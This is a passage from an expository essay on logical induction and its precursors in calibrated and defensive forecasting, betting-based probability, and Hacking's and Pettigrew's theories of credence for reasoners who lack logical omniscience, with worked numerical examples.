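where E_n is the market's expectation on day n. We can express this expectation as the price of a bundle that contains a hundredth of a share in each of 100 sentences: "the later price of φ_n is above 0", "above 0.01", and so on up to "above 0.99". If the later price turns out to be 73 cents, then 73 of these sentences are true and the bundle pays 73 cents. Now let φ_n cost 40 cents today while the bundle costs 60. A trader buys φ_n, sells the bundle and pockets 20 cents. On day f(n) it sells φ_n at whatever the price then is, which covers what it owes on the bundle. (The theorem uses finer and finer bundles.)

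From a stronger form of this result, Garrabrant and colleagues obtain self-trust, which they write loosely as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

On the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, the inductor is already at least about 95% confident of φ, even if it thinks φ unlikely without that supposition. The exact theorem blurs the boundary at p because of sentences like "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, that sentence is false, so the inductor is right to distrust that price.

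### The universal semimeasure

Logical inductors can predict both theorems and data. For data, the standard of comparison is the universal semimeasure M, from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. M(σ) is the probability that the output of a computer that can run any program begins with the string of bits σ, if each bit of the program is chosen by a coin toss. A 20-bit program that prints σ contributes 2^(−20), about one in a million, to M(σ), so strings with short descriptions get high probabilities. M is called a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, so M(σ0) + M(σ1) can be less than M(σ). M predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, but no program can compute it.

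To make the comparison, we add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and read them as bits of data. Let P_∞(σ) be the limiting price of the claim that the data begin with σ. Then there is a positive constant C such that P_∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ) for every σ. In outline, a trader could enforce this by budgeting money for each string in proportion to M(σ), which a program can approximate from below. If the price were M(σ)/1,000, a budget of M(σ) dollars would buy 1,000 shares. If no such C existed, the trader could find better and better bargains, with no limit to its possible gain, and keep its total spending bounded by staking less on the more extreme ones.

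No constant works in the other direction. P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, written as bits. M gives this set probability 0, because a computer fed with coin tosses has probability 0 of printing such an extension. But P_∞ is uncomputable, and the comparison applies only to P_∞, not to the prices on any particular day.

### The seventeen desiderata

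Before stating their criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner without logical omniscience. The table gives the main early source they credit for each property.

| | Desideratum | Credited to | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program can compute the credences | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Gaifman, 1964 | Yes |
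| 3 | Approximate coherence before then | Good, 1950 | Yes |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Savage, 1967 | Yes |
| 5 | Calibration | Pascal | Yes |
| 6 | No lasting certainty without proof | Carnap, 1962 | Yes |
| 7 | Positive probability for every consistent theory a program can list | Demski, 2012 | Yes |
| 8 | Dominance over the universal semimeasure | Solomonoff, 1964 | Yes |
| 9 | Approximately Bayesian conditional credences | Good, 1950; Glymour, 1980 | Yes |
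| 10 | Knowledge of its own credences | Hintikka, 1962 | Yes |
| 11 | Trust in its future credences | Hilbert, 1902 | Yes |
| 12 | No practical Dutch book | Hacking, 1967; Eells, 1990 | Yes |
| 13 | Certainty of a universal claim once all its instances are in | Gaifman, 1964 | No |
| 14 | Efficiency in practice | Aaronson, 2013 | No |
| 15 | Effort directed at the claims a decision needs | Savage, 1967 | No |
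| 16 | Sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Cohen, 1990, and others | Unclear |
| 17 | Credit to a new theory for explaining old evidence | Glymour, 1980 | Unclear |

They designed the method to meet only numbers 1 and 12 and then proved that 2 to 11 follow, which is their best evidence that the criterion captures something general about good reasoning. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can meet number 13. They acknowledge that a "yes" in the table can be weaker than it looks, because many of these properties hold only asymptotically.

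### No useful convergence rates

Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, for every margin ε, there is a day N after which P_n(φ_n) is always within ε of the right value. The definition puts no limit on how large N can be. They expect a trade-off between an inductor's running time and how fast its prices converge, but leave the size of that trade-off as an open problem.

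We can at least put a limit on the number of mistakes made by the market that their algorithm builds. Suppose the trader that buys theorems below 90 cents is tenth on the list, with a budget of $1. Its weight in the trading firm is 1/2^11, so by the calculation in the last section it can gain at most 3 × 2,048 = $6,144. It gains at least 10 cents from each completed purchase, so it can complete at most 61,440 of them. However, we can infer little from this about when the mistakes will stop, because the trader has to wait for a proof after every purchase. It could wait thousands of years while the market misprices the next theorems in the sequence.

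Meanwhile, the prices can be incoherent. In one of the paper's illustrations, the price on day 17 is 12 cents for "φ and ψ" but only 1 cent for ψ. Dividing the first price by the second, the usual formula for the credence in φ given ψ, gives 1,200%, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the result at 100%. They prove that, even with this crude cap, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added as an axiom. That theorem also allows the conditional credences to be poor on any given day.

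The algorithm also can't direct its computation toward a particular question, so someone who needs good odds on one digit of pi by Friday can't make it focus on that digit.

### Weaker and universal versions of the criterion

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* argues that a market that quotes P_∞ every day fails the logical induction criterion, even though P_∞ is coherent. Take independent sentences that describe the bits of an unknown string. The first ten bits have 1,024 possibilities whose prices add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. Each day a trader sells whatever it holds and spends $1 on the next possibility, going through all the strings of one length before moving on to longer ones. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than $1. But at ten bits it eventually owns at least 1,024 shares of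 one sentence, and at twenty bits more than a million, and in some plausible world those shares pay out. Its possible gain has no limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor's prices can change, so the trader can't count on selling yesterday's shares for what it paid.

The post concludes that the criterion is too strong and suggests two ways to weaken it. One would count a trader as exploiting the market only if its gains are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's value to tend to infinity, whereas the trader above is usually a dollar down and only occasionally far ahead. A reply argues that the second change wouldn't help, because a trader could look for ever stronger claims priced at no more than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and spend those amounts on them. Each purchase buys at least one share, so if all the claims are true, the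 trader's value rises without limit and never falls back.

How much this matters is debatable. A market can satisfy the criterion for one deductive process because someone tailored it to that list of theorems. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is more interesting because it produces a logical inductor for any deductive process it is given. Unpublished work reportedly shows that a looser criterion, which does allow constant prices, is equivalent to the original when a method must succeed for every deductive process. If that is right, weakening the criterion would admit few methods that anyone would want.

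*Universal Inductors* uses "universal" differently. A universal inductor starts with no theorems and takes in a theory only by conditioning on its axioms, so conditional probabilities make sense at every stage and not just in the limit. The post leaves open whether the limits of any two universal inductors must dominate each other, meaning that each is at least some fixed fraction of the other on every string. Any two universal semimeasures do dominate each other, but *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that for each pair of such predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

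*The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that logical inductors over the same theory can also disagree persistently. Let φ_n be the sentence "the first market's price for φ_n on day n is below 50 cents". The first market's day-n prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents. A second market, built to withstand traders with enough time to compute the first market's prices, has day-n prices that tend to $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. Both markets are logical inductors, yet for large n their day-n prices for φ_n differ by about 50 cents. Their average is not a logical inductor, because it prices the true sentences near 75 cents and the false ones near 25 cents, so a trader can tell from the price which sentences are true and profit.

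The second market beats the first by allowing its traders more time, but the choice of polynomial time may matter less than this suggests. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* sketches a proof that if we keep only days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2^n) for each n) of an ordinary logical inductor, even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the resulting market. The gaps between the remaining days are so long that an exponential-time trader in the new market counts as a polynomial-time trader in the original one.

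*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a variant that does not involve limits. It applies the betting test to language models, using a finite set of propositions whose logical relations an inference system supplies. It defines a model's exploitability as the largest profit a trader can guarantee by buying or selling at most one share in total. For the mutually exclusive sentences from the last section, priced at 0.70 and 0.60, the best trade is to sell half a share of each. The trader receives 0.65 and pays out at most 0.50, so the exploitability is 0.15. The paper also defines versions for restricted classes of traders, and it requires a model to give a proposition the same credence whatever the wording of the question. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this measure can be applied to a single day's credences, but it needs the logical relations in advance, while a logical inductor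 has to learn them.

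## What came from online forecasting and betting theory

A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no bettor of a limited kind can keep getting richer at its expense. Statisticians and theoretical computer scientists used similar tests well before 2016, but for events in the world rather than mathematical sentences. Their standard example is a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each morning and sees by evening whether it rained. They also knew how to choose a forecast that a bettor cannot profit from.

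### Calibration against any weather

It rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives about a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no fixed rule for turning past weather into forecasts can guarantee this. In Dawid's example, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so the forecasts cannot be calibrated.

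In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a way around this, in which the forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random. The weather may depend on the forecaster's method and on everything so far, but not on today's random choice. Under that condition, calibration is almost certain for every sequence of outcomes, as *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) recounts.

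A later method of Foster's, from 1999, works roughly as follows. The forecaster uses only whole percentages and keeps a record for each one, comparing how often it rained on the days it was announced with how often it should have. It can't rain too seldom at 0% or too often at 100%. So either some percentage has a perfect record, and the forecaster announces it, or there are two neighbours, say 30% and 31%, where it has rained too often at 30% and too seldom at 31%. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random. Rain would worsen the record at 30% but improve it at 31%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Since the weather can't depend on which one the forecaster picks, choosing between them with the right odds makes the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel.

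The calibration error of methods like this also shrinks at a known rate. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), if we ignore errors below a fixed tolerance, such as one percentage point, the remaining error after T days is at most proportional to 1/√T, and no method can do better in general. Cutting this error to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many days.

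Such a forecaster could predict whether each successive digit of pi is a 7, and it would be calibrated without any assumption that the digits behave randomly. But someone would have to tell it each digit before it forecast the next.

### Testing a theory by betting against it

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory on betting games in their 2001 book, *Probability and Finance*. They prove the classical theorems by describing betting strategies that make a player rich, without ever risking bankruptcy, if a theorem's prediction fails (Shafer 2007, *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*).

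Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, set out the simplest game. A player called Skeptic starts with $1. Each day the forecaster announces a probability p_n, and Skeptic buys s_n shares in rain at that price, or sells them if s_n is negative. The outcome y_n is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so Skeptic's capital becomes

K_n = K_(n−1) + s_n(y_n − p_n).

Skeptic must never make a bet that could take the capital below zero. The more Skeptic multiplies the original dollar, the stronger the evidence against the forecaster.

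Suppose the forecast is 50% every day for 1,000 days, and it rains on 600 of them. If Skeptic stakes a tenth of the capital on rain each day, the dollar grows to 1.1^600 × 0.9^400, or about $3.4 million. If the true chance of rain had been 50% each day, Skeptic would have had at most one chance in 3.4 million of ever becoming that rich. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved a converse in 1939. For any event to which a theory gives a probability below one in a million, some strategy turns $1 into more than $1 million if the event happens. Any ordinary statistical test can therefore be replaced by a betting strategy.

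Exploitation in logical induction is the same type of test, since it also depends on whether a bettor can make unlimited gains with limited losses. The proofs of the theorems about logical inductors are similar too. However, Skeptic's capital is cash, because every bet settles by evening. A trader in logical induction may hold mostly shares in undecided sentences, and it can exploit the market without ever collecting the money.

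### Choosing the price that defeats the bettor

Vovk and colleagues turned this test into a method of forecasting, which they call defensive forecasting. Suppose Skeptic has to say in advance how many shares, S(p), to buy at each possible price p, and S is continuous. The forecaster then chooses a price where S(p) = 0. If there is no such price, the forecaster chooses 1 if Skeptic always buys and 0 if Skeptic always sells. Skeptic's capital then can't rise, whatever the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues later used the same argument to set the price of one sentence against one trader.

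The step from one price to many also has a precedent. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with a 2004 version for forecasts over many possible outcomes.

To get calibrated forecasts, Vovk and colleagues give Skeptic a separate account for each narrow range of forecasts and each direction of error. One account might bet that it rains too often when the forecast is near 30%, and another that it rains too seldom. The forecaster then defeats the sum of all these bets, much as the logical induction algorithm defeats its trading firm. After some simplification the sum becomes

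S(p) = Σ K(p, p_i)(y_i − p_i),

where the sum runs over past days and the weight K(p, p_i) is larger when the old forecast p_i was closer to p. The forecaster therefore picks a probability at which past errors on similar forecasts cancel out. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe such predictions as derived "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

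Vovk and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as the running frequency of ones. They fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, then rose again when the ones began but slowed near 50%. The program found each forecast by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. Halving works because there is only one price to set, whereas the logical induction algorithm has to search through lists of prices.

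Dawid's contrary weather doesn't defeat this forecaster. Its forecasts approach 50%, and it rains when they are just below 50% but not when they are at or just above it. A bettor whose orders change continuously with the forecast can't separate the two cases sharply enough to profit. Logical inductors handle sentences about their own prices in the same way, using a method that was at least eleven years old in 2016.

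Traders who react to current prices also had a counterpart in experts whose advice can depend continuously on the forecast itself. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, combined the advice of several such experts so that the forecaster's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most a constant that depends on the number of experts. In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk proved explicit limits on calibration error that hold after any finite number of days.

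Perdomo and Recht also connect defensive forecasting with outcome indistinguishability, a standard that computer scientists proposed in 2021. Forecasts meet this standard if no test in a chosen class can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. Choosing a class of tests is similar to limiting traders to polynomial time in logical induction.

### A market that learns from its bettors

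Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied a market where everyone follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. They showed that the price at which purchases and sales balance is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose two bettors have $50 each, and one thinks the chance of rain is 90% while the other thinks it is 30%. The price is then 60 cents. The first bettor stakes $37.50 on rain and the second stakes $25 against it. If it rains, they end the day with $75 and $25, and the next day's price is 75 cents if their beliefs stay the same. Bayes' theorem gives the same result if we treat each bettor's share of the money as the probability that that bettor is right.

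Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, the sum of −ln of the probability given to each actual outcome. They prove that the market's total log loss is at most ln(1/w_i) more than that of any bettor i, where w_i is the share of the money that bettor started with. With 100 bettors who start with equal money, the market stays within about 4.6 of the best one, regardless of the number of rounds and even if an adversary picks the outcomes. In a simulation with 100 bettors whose beliefs never changed, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely for 150 rounds.

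Even a bettor who starts with 1/2^1000 of the money adds only about 693 to this limit. But if the trader in two exclusive sentences is thousandth on the logical induction algorithm's list, a mistake could go uncorrected for more than 10^300 days. This is partly because Kelly bettors reinvest their winnings every round, so a good bettor's wealth grows exponentially. A trader in logical induction can also reinvest, but it may have to wait for a proof before its winnings are safe to stake.

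### What the 2016 paper cites

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the work of Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock as closely related to theirs and say that their results extend its idea to every sentence of a formal language. They cite nothing by Foster, Vohra, Shafer, Vovk or Takemura. The shorter version they published in 2017 doesn't cite Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock either.

These omissions are not evidence of borrowing, because the argument for choosing a price is short and people had rediscovered it before. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces it to the computer scientist Leonid Levin and lists two later rediscoveries, one by Sham Kakade and Foster and one by Takemura and colleagues.

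Still, defensive forecasting seems closer to logical induction than the Kelly market is. In the Kelly market, bettors trade with one another, and each has an opinion about the event. In defensive forecasting and logical induction, bettors trade against a forecaster who sets the prices, and they don't need an opinion about the event if they can find a flaw in those prices.

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) adapted logical inductors to predict endless sequences of observations from partial patterns, such as "each odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it", when the other bits may follow no pattern. Kosoy notes that similar ideas had appeared in defensive forecasting in a simpler setting, where each forecast is a single probability for the next bit.

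### Bets that settle late or never

The table compares these methods with logical induction.

| | Who bets | When the outcome is known | Do logical relations affect payoffs? | Rates proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | No one; the test is calibration | After each forecast | No | Error beyond a fixed tolerance shrinks like 1/√T |
| Shafer and Vovk | A bettor who can't go into debt | After each forecast | No | At most a 1/C chance of multiplying the capital by C, if the forecasts are right |
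| Vovk and colleagues | A bettor with a continuous strategy | After each forecast | No | Capital never rises; later work limits calibration error |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | Kelly bettors with their own beliefs | After each round | No | Total log loss within ln(1/w_i) of bettor i |
| Garrabrant and colleagues | Every polynomial-time trader with continuous orders | When a proof appears, if ever | Yes, once the theorems are listed | No useful rate |

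The main novelty of logical induction is in the third and fourth columns. If the Kelly market takes bets on whether the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, no one can settle them, so no money changes hands and the bets don't improve the market's prices.

A limited delay would be easy to handle. If every answer came within nine days, we could run ten copies of an ordinary forecaster in rotation, and each copy would receive the answer to its last question before it got the next. If delays have no limit, no fixed number of copies is enough. A forecaster might get 10,000 questions before the first answer arrives, and if all 10,000 have the same answer and nothing indicates what it is, any method could be badly wrong on every one. This is one reason logical induction has no counterpart to the 1/√T rate. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied forecasting with unlimited delays earlier in 2016, and the logical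 induction paper cites that work.

Delays also make it hard for a trader to track which of its bets are unsettled. A trader who buys underpriced claims about remote digits has to limit its unsettled bets, but checking whether the listed theorems settle a bet can take longer than the trader is allowed to run. In the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, the trader spends at most n steps on each check on day n, and treats a bet as open until a check succeeds. It never holds more than one share in total across its open bets. It may have to wait a very long time, but a check eventually succeeds for every decidable sentence, and then the trader can buy again.

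In the weather games, rain on Monday has no effect on what Tuesday's bets pay. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the method to forecasts with several possible outcomes, but the rules fix the list of outcomes from the start. In logical induction, such constraints appear over time as theorems and change the value of shares that traders already hold. The trader who sold A at 70 cents and B at 60 cents is guaranteed a profit once "not both A and B" appears on the list, even though no one knows whether either sentence is true. None of the earlier methods described here lets a bettor win this way.

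Some bets never settle, such as a bet on the consistency of Peano arithmetic in a market over that theory. The criterion still rules out letting the price of such a sentence fall to zero. But a reasoner who quoted that price would never have to pay anyone, and it is less clear than in the weather games why the reasoner should count the trader's gain as its own loss.

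## Hacking: betting only on what can be found out

In 1967 Ian Hacking built a theory of credence around the fact that a bettor can collect only after somebody has found out who won. The usual Dutch book argument leaves this out. Under its definition, a bookmaker has a sure win if logic guarantees that his bets will pay more than they cost, even if nobody can show it. His essay *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which opens with Savage's remark about the remote digit of pi, examines what the argument can still establish between people who bet in the ordinary way.

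### Bets that pay on discovery

Suppose a $1 bet on A pays out when someone discovers that A is true, and otherwise pays nothing. If your credences obey the standard axioms, no bookmaker can be sure of a profit from such bets, because every outcome might still come to light. But other credences are safe too. By the standard axioms, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B exclude each other. For bets that pay on discovery, it is enough that

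P(A or B) ≥ P(A) + P(B).

To see why, take a thousand-digit number N that is not divisible by 2 or 5, so that all its prime factors end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Let A be "N is composite and its smallest prime factor ends in 1 or 3", and let B be the same sentence with "7 or 9". Then "A or B" is equivalent to "N is composite". A computer can often show quickly that N is composite without finding any factors, but finding them may take impractically long.

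Suppose your credences are 0.4 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.9 in "N is composite". Together these violate the standard axiom. A bookmaker sells you a bet on "N is composite" for 90 cents and buys bets on A and B from you for 80 cents in total. If N turns out to be prime, he keeps the 10-cent difference. He also keeps it if someone finds the smallest factor, because the payouts then cancel. But he can't be sure of winning, because if a computer shows that N is composite and nobody ever factors it, he owes you $1 and collects nothing on A or B.

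The opposite mistake still guarantees you a loss. If your credence in "N is composite" is only 0.7, he sells you A and B for 80 cents and buys "N is composite" from you for 70. Anyone who finds the smallest factor has also shown that N is composite, so he keeps his 10 cents whatever people discover. Obeying the standard axioms is therefore sufficient but not necessary for avoiding a real Dutch book.

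It is debatable whether these prices measure credence in A. You might be nearly certain that N is composite but pay only 40 cents for each of the other bets because you doubt that anyone will factor N. The price would be closer to your credence that someone will discover A than to your credence in A itself. Logical induction avoids this problem by valuing shares in plausible worlds, where a trader can get credit for owning both A and B before anyone finds the factors.

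### Personal possibility

Hacking noticed that the axioms of probability can refer to possibility where they usually refer to logical truth and incompatibility. Eells gives a version of them in this form, slightly different from Hacking's own:

1. P(A) ≥ 0.
2. P(A) = 1 if not-A is not possible.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if "A and B" is not possible.

If "possible" means logically possible, these are the usual axioms. Hacking reads it as personally possible, meaning that the person does not know the sentence to be false. The second axiom then requires certainty only about what the person knows to be true, and the third applies only when the person knows that the two sentences exclude each other.

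Credences of 1/10 in each value of the remote digit of pi now obey the axioms. The bettor knows that exactly one of the ten values is correct, so his credences must add up to 1, and they do. But he doesn't know which nine are wrong, so no axiom requires him to give those nine a credence of 0.

The theory assigns credences to sentences rather than propositions because philosophers often treat logically equivalent sentences as expressing the same proposition. On that view, anyone who knew one logical truth would know them all, and the theory would have no logical ignorance to describe.

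Hacking's account also needs a narrow sense of knowledge, which he calls the examiner's view. An examiner gives no marks for a conclusion that a candidate could have drawn but didn't. Similarly, on this view a person may know p, know that p implies q, and know how to use modus ponens, the rule that leads from these to q, but still not know q because they have never combined the two.

The theory needs this restriction to avoid logical omniscience. Eells points out that first-order logic has complete proof systems in which modus ponens is the only rule. If people automatically knew whatever followed by this rule from what they already knew, anyone who knew the axioms of such a system would know every truth of first-order logic.

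Personal possibility is the first in a series of theories. Each later theory assumes that the person knows more of the consequences of what he knows, so fewer sentences remain possible for him. Hacking puts divine possibility last, where the knower is a being who knows every consequence. The theories in between are harder to specify than one might expect, because even one easy rule such as modus ponens, applied without limit, takes a person most of the way to divine possibility. An intermediate theory would need something like a maximum number of steps.

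Pettigrew later kept Hacking's idea but defined personal possibility by what a person's thinking and experience have ruled out, without mentioning knowledge. In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber used a similar idea to explain how a long-known fact can support a new theory.

### An opponent who knows no more than you

Hacking gives the new axioms their own betting argument. He proves that if your credences obey them, someone who knows no more than you do can't know that he will win from you. The bookmaker who has calculated the digit of pi can still be sure of winning, but he knows more than you do, just like a bookmaker who has seen how the coin landed.

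Hacking deliberately treats the two bookmakers alike. He thought it reasonable to investigate some mathematical questions by experiment. Eells agrees, and gives the example of blackjack strategies, which were intractable to compare by mathematics alone but could be ranked by simulating games. A player's rationality depends on what he knows and how reliable his methods are, and it makes little difference whether he could in principle have proved the result.

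The theorem ensures that your opponent can't know he will win, even if logic guarantees that he will. Suppose a student sells a classmate a $1 bet on Peirce's law for 60 cents, and neither has yet filled in the truth table. Logic guarantees the classmate a profit of 40 cents, so under the standard theory this is a Dutch book. By Hacking's standard the seller has done nothing wrong, because neither student knows who will win.

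### The price of a calculation

Savage had wanted advice for someone who could calculate the answer, but only with effort. In Hacking's example, a man has to compare two products of binary numbers. He may guess or calculate, and he wins a prize if he is right.

| Answer | Credence | Prize | Expected winnings from this guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Second product is larger | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
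| They are equal | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |

Without calculating, the man can expect 80 cents whichever answer he gives. If he calculates, he will collect the prize for the true answer, so he expects $0.80 + $0.80 + $0.80 = $2.40 before costs. The calculation is worth the difference, $1.60. If each step costs 25 cents, six steps cost $1.50 and leave him 10 cents better off than guessing, while seven cost $1.75 and leave him 15 cents worse off. He should calculate if it takes at most six steps.

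In general, if answer i has credence p_i and prize x_i, calculating is worth

Σ p_i x_i − (the largest p_i x_i).

The two terms are equal for a logically omniscient agent. Hacking's man can get a positive figure because the restated axioms let him be unsure of the answer.

The same method can show how much part of a calculation is worth. A product of binary numbers ends in 1 only if both factors do, so the man can compare the last digits of the two products without multiplying anything. Suppose this takes one step, which costs 25 cents, and he thinks that unequal products have different last digits half the time. He gives credence 0.4 to the digits differing, in which case the products can't be equal and a guess between the other two answers is worth $1. If the digits match, each answer has credence 1/3, and the best guess is "equal", worth $1.33. On average he expects $1.20, which is 40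 cents more than before, so the comparison is worth making. This assumes that he will adopt the credences he now holds conditional on what the digits show. Hacking was one of the first to stress that no axiom about credences at a single time requires him to do so.

Savage suspected that any account of the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. Hacking's example contains no contradiction, but it leaves out a cost. To find out that six steps are worth paying for, the man has to do three multiplications, two additions, a subtraction and a division. At 25 cents each, these would cost $1.75, more than he can gain by comparing the products. Working out whether to do these seven steps would take yet another calculation. He also has to know roughly how many steps he would be paying for. For multiplication he can tell from the lengths of the numbers, but nobody can tell how many steps it will take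 to prove an open conjecture.

### Eells's objections

Eells accepts that the standard axioms are unrealistic but thinks Hacking "goes too far". If your betting opponent isn't allowed to know more than you do, he can't know about an incoherence you have missed. Eells concludes that Hacking's theory requires only that you not know that you are incoherent.

This slightly understates what the axioms require. Suppose you know that A and B exclude each other, and you have credence 0.3 in each and 0.8 in "A or B", but you have never compared the three numbers. You violate the restated third axiom, which requires your credence in "A or B" to be 0.6, even though you aren't aware of any mistake.

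The objection does more damage to the betting argument. Your opponent may not have compared the three numbers either, in which case he doesn't know that he could win. Hacking's theorem shows that if you obey the axioms, such an opponent can't know that he will win. It doesn't show that you have to obey them, and if you wanted only this protection, you could get it by betting with people who don't do the arithmetic.

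Eells also objects that the agent can decide how complex a logical fact must be before he may overlook it. Under Hacking's axioms, someone who never fills in the four-row truth table for Peirce's law is no less rational than someone who has missed a thousand-page proof. Hacking can partly answer this by assigning a monetary cost to thinking. If a dollar depends on the formula and filling in the table costs a few cents, guessing is a bad decision, even if the credences behind it are permissible.

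But that reply depends on the credences. Suppose the man with the binary products gives 0.98 to "the first is larger" and 0.01 to each of the other answers, for no reason. Guessing is now worth $1.96 to him and calculating $2.02 before costs, so he shouldn't pay for even one step. The axioms permit this baseless confidence, even though it gives him no reason to check his answer, so Eells seems right here that the theory is too weak.

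Eells proposes that whether a rational agent has to see a logical fact should depend on the fact's complexity, or else that rationality should be treated as a matter of degree. He leaves the measure of complexity for others to develop. Such a measure is hard to define for single facts. The length of the shortest proof is an obvious candidate, but a short proof can be very hard to find. For example, the factors of a thousand-digit number fit on a page, and a computer can quickly check them by multiplying, but finding them might take centuries.

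Running time also fails to measure the difficulty of a single question. Of the ten programs that each print a different digit and stop, one immediately gives the 10^100th digit of pi. Computer scientists therefore measure the difficulty of infinite families of questions, such as "What is the nth digit of pi?"

### The same man under logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues call Hacking's methods "ultimately unsatisfactory" but describe their own approach as similar in spirit. Both theories replace the all-knowing bookmaker of the Dutch book argument with a more limited one. In Hacking's theory, the bookmaker can't know more than the reasoner does, so a more ignorant reasoner faces a weaker bookmaker. Logical induction instead limits the traders' computing time, and this limit stays the same however little the reasoner knows, which is closer to what Eells wanted.

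A trader may also have information that the market lacks. For example, some polynomial-time trader has the 10^100th digit of pi written into its program. Hacking would not allow this trader to bet on the digit against someone who hadn't calculated it, but the logical induction criterion allows such bets and rules out only unlimited gains.

Now suppose the man has to compare a new pair of products every day, and each time he has credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Hacking's axioms let him keep these credences as long as he proves nothing. Even if someone tells him each answer the next morning, and only one pair in a thousand turns out to be equal, the axioms don't require him to lower his credence of 0.2 that the next pair is equal.

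A logical inductor can't do this forever. Suppose an efficient program supplies n-digit numbers on day n. Long multiplication takes roughly n² steps, so a polynomial-time trader can work out each day's answer and buy it for 40 or 20 cents. The prices of the true answers must therefore approach $1, even if the theorems reach the list much later.

The numbers might instead be so large that only a short formula can specify them, and no trader can multiply them in time. Suppose one pair in a thousand is equal and the equal pairs are pseudorandom, so no efficient rule can select pairs that are equal more or less often than that. The price of "equal" must then fall towards a tenth of a cent.

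But the inductor only has to learn this eventually, and it may assign the answers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first million days. On any one day, Hacking's axioms are stricter than logical induction. They require the man's three credences to add up to 1 today, because he already knows that exactly one answer is right. A logical inductor may price all three answers at 90 cents even if the theorem that exactly one is right has long been on the list.

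The criterion also doesn't help the man decide whether to pay for a seventh step. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a method for making decisions should do only enough computation to make the right choice clear. Their own algorithm does the same work each day whether the prize is $2 or $2 million. One could put a logical inductor's prices into Hacking's formula in place of the man's credences to estimate what a separate calculation would be worth. But the estimate would be only as good as the prices used, and on any given day those could be as baseless as a credence of 0.98.

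## Recent norms for credences under logical ignorance

Hacking's axioms apply to a person's credences on one occasion. They don't cover how those credences should change when the person works something out, and Eells complained that people can satisfy them without ever working anything out. Pettigrew keeps Hacking's approach and tries to fill both gaps. Other philosophers have proposed norms for reasoning instead, or defended logical omniscience as an ideal.

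### Credences as averages over worlds

Pettigrew's central norm, which he calls Personal Probabilism, is that a person's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds they haven't yet ruled out:

c(X) = Σ λ_w · v_w(X)

Here v_w(X) is 1 if X is true in world w and 0 if it is false. The weights λ_w can't be negative and must add up to 1. For the remote digit of pi, a weight of 1/10 on each of the ten possible values gives the usual credences.

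De Finetti proved that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit in every world considered if and only if the credences are not an average of this kind.

In Pettigrew's example, someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B". If they haven't noticed how C is built, there are eight worlds, one for each combination of truth values. Any credences from 0 to 1 then satisfy the norm, even 0.9 in A and 0.1 in C. Once they notice, four worlds remain, and their credence in C must be at least as high as each of their credences in A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they then learn that A and B exclude each other, three worlds remain, and their credence in C must equal the sum.

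Pettigrew also supports this norm with an argument about accuracy instead of bets. One common measure penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth value. Someone with credence 0.3 in A and 0.3 in not-A gets a total penalty of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, whether or not A is true. With 0.5 in each, the penalty would be 0.50. If the person can see that exactly one of the two is true, the first pair of credences gets a larger penalty in every world the person hasn't ruled out, so it is irrational.

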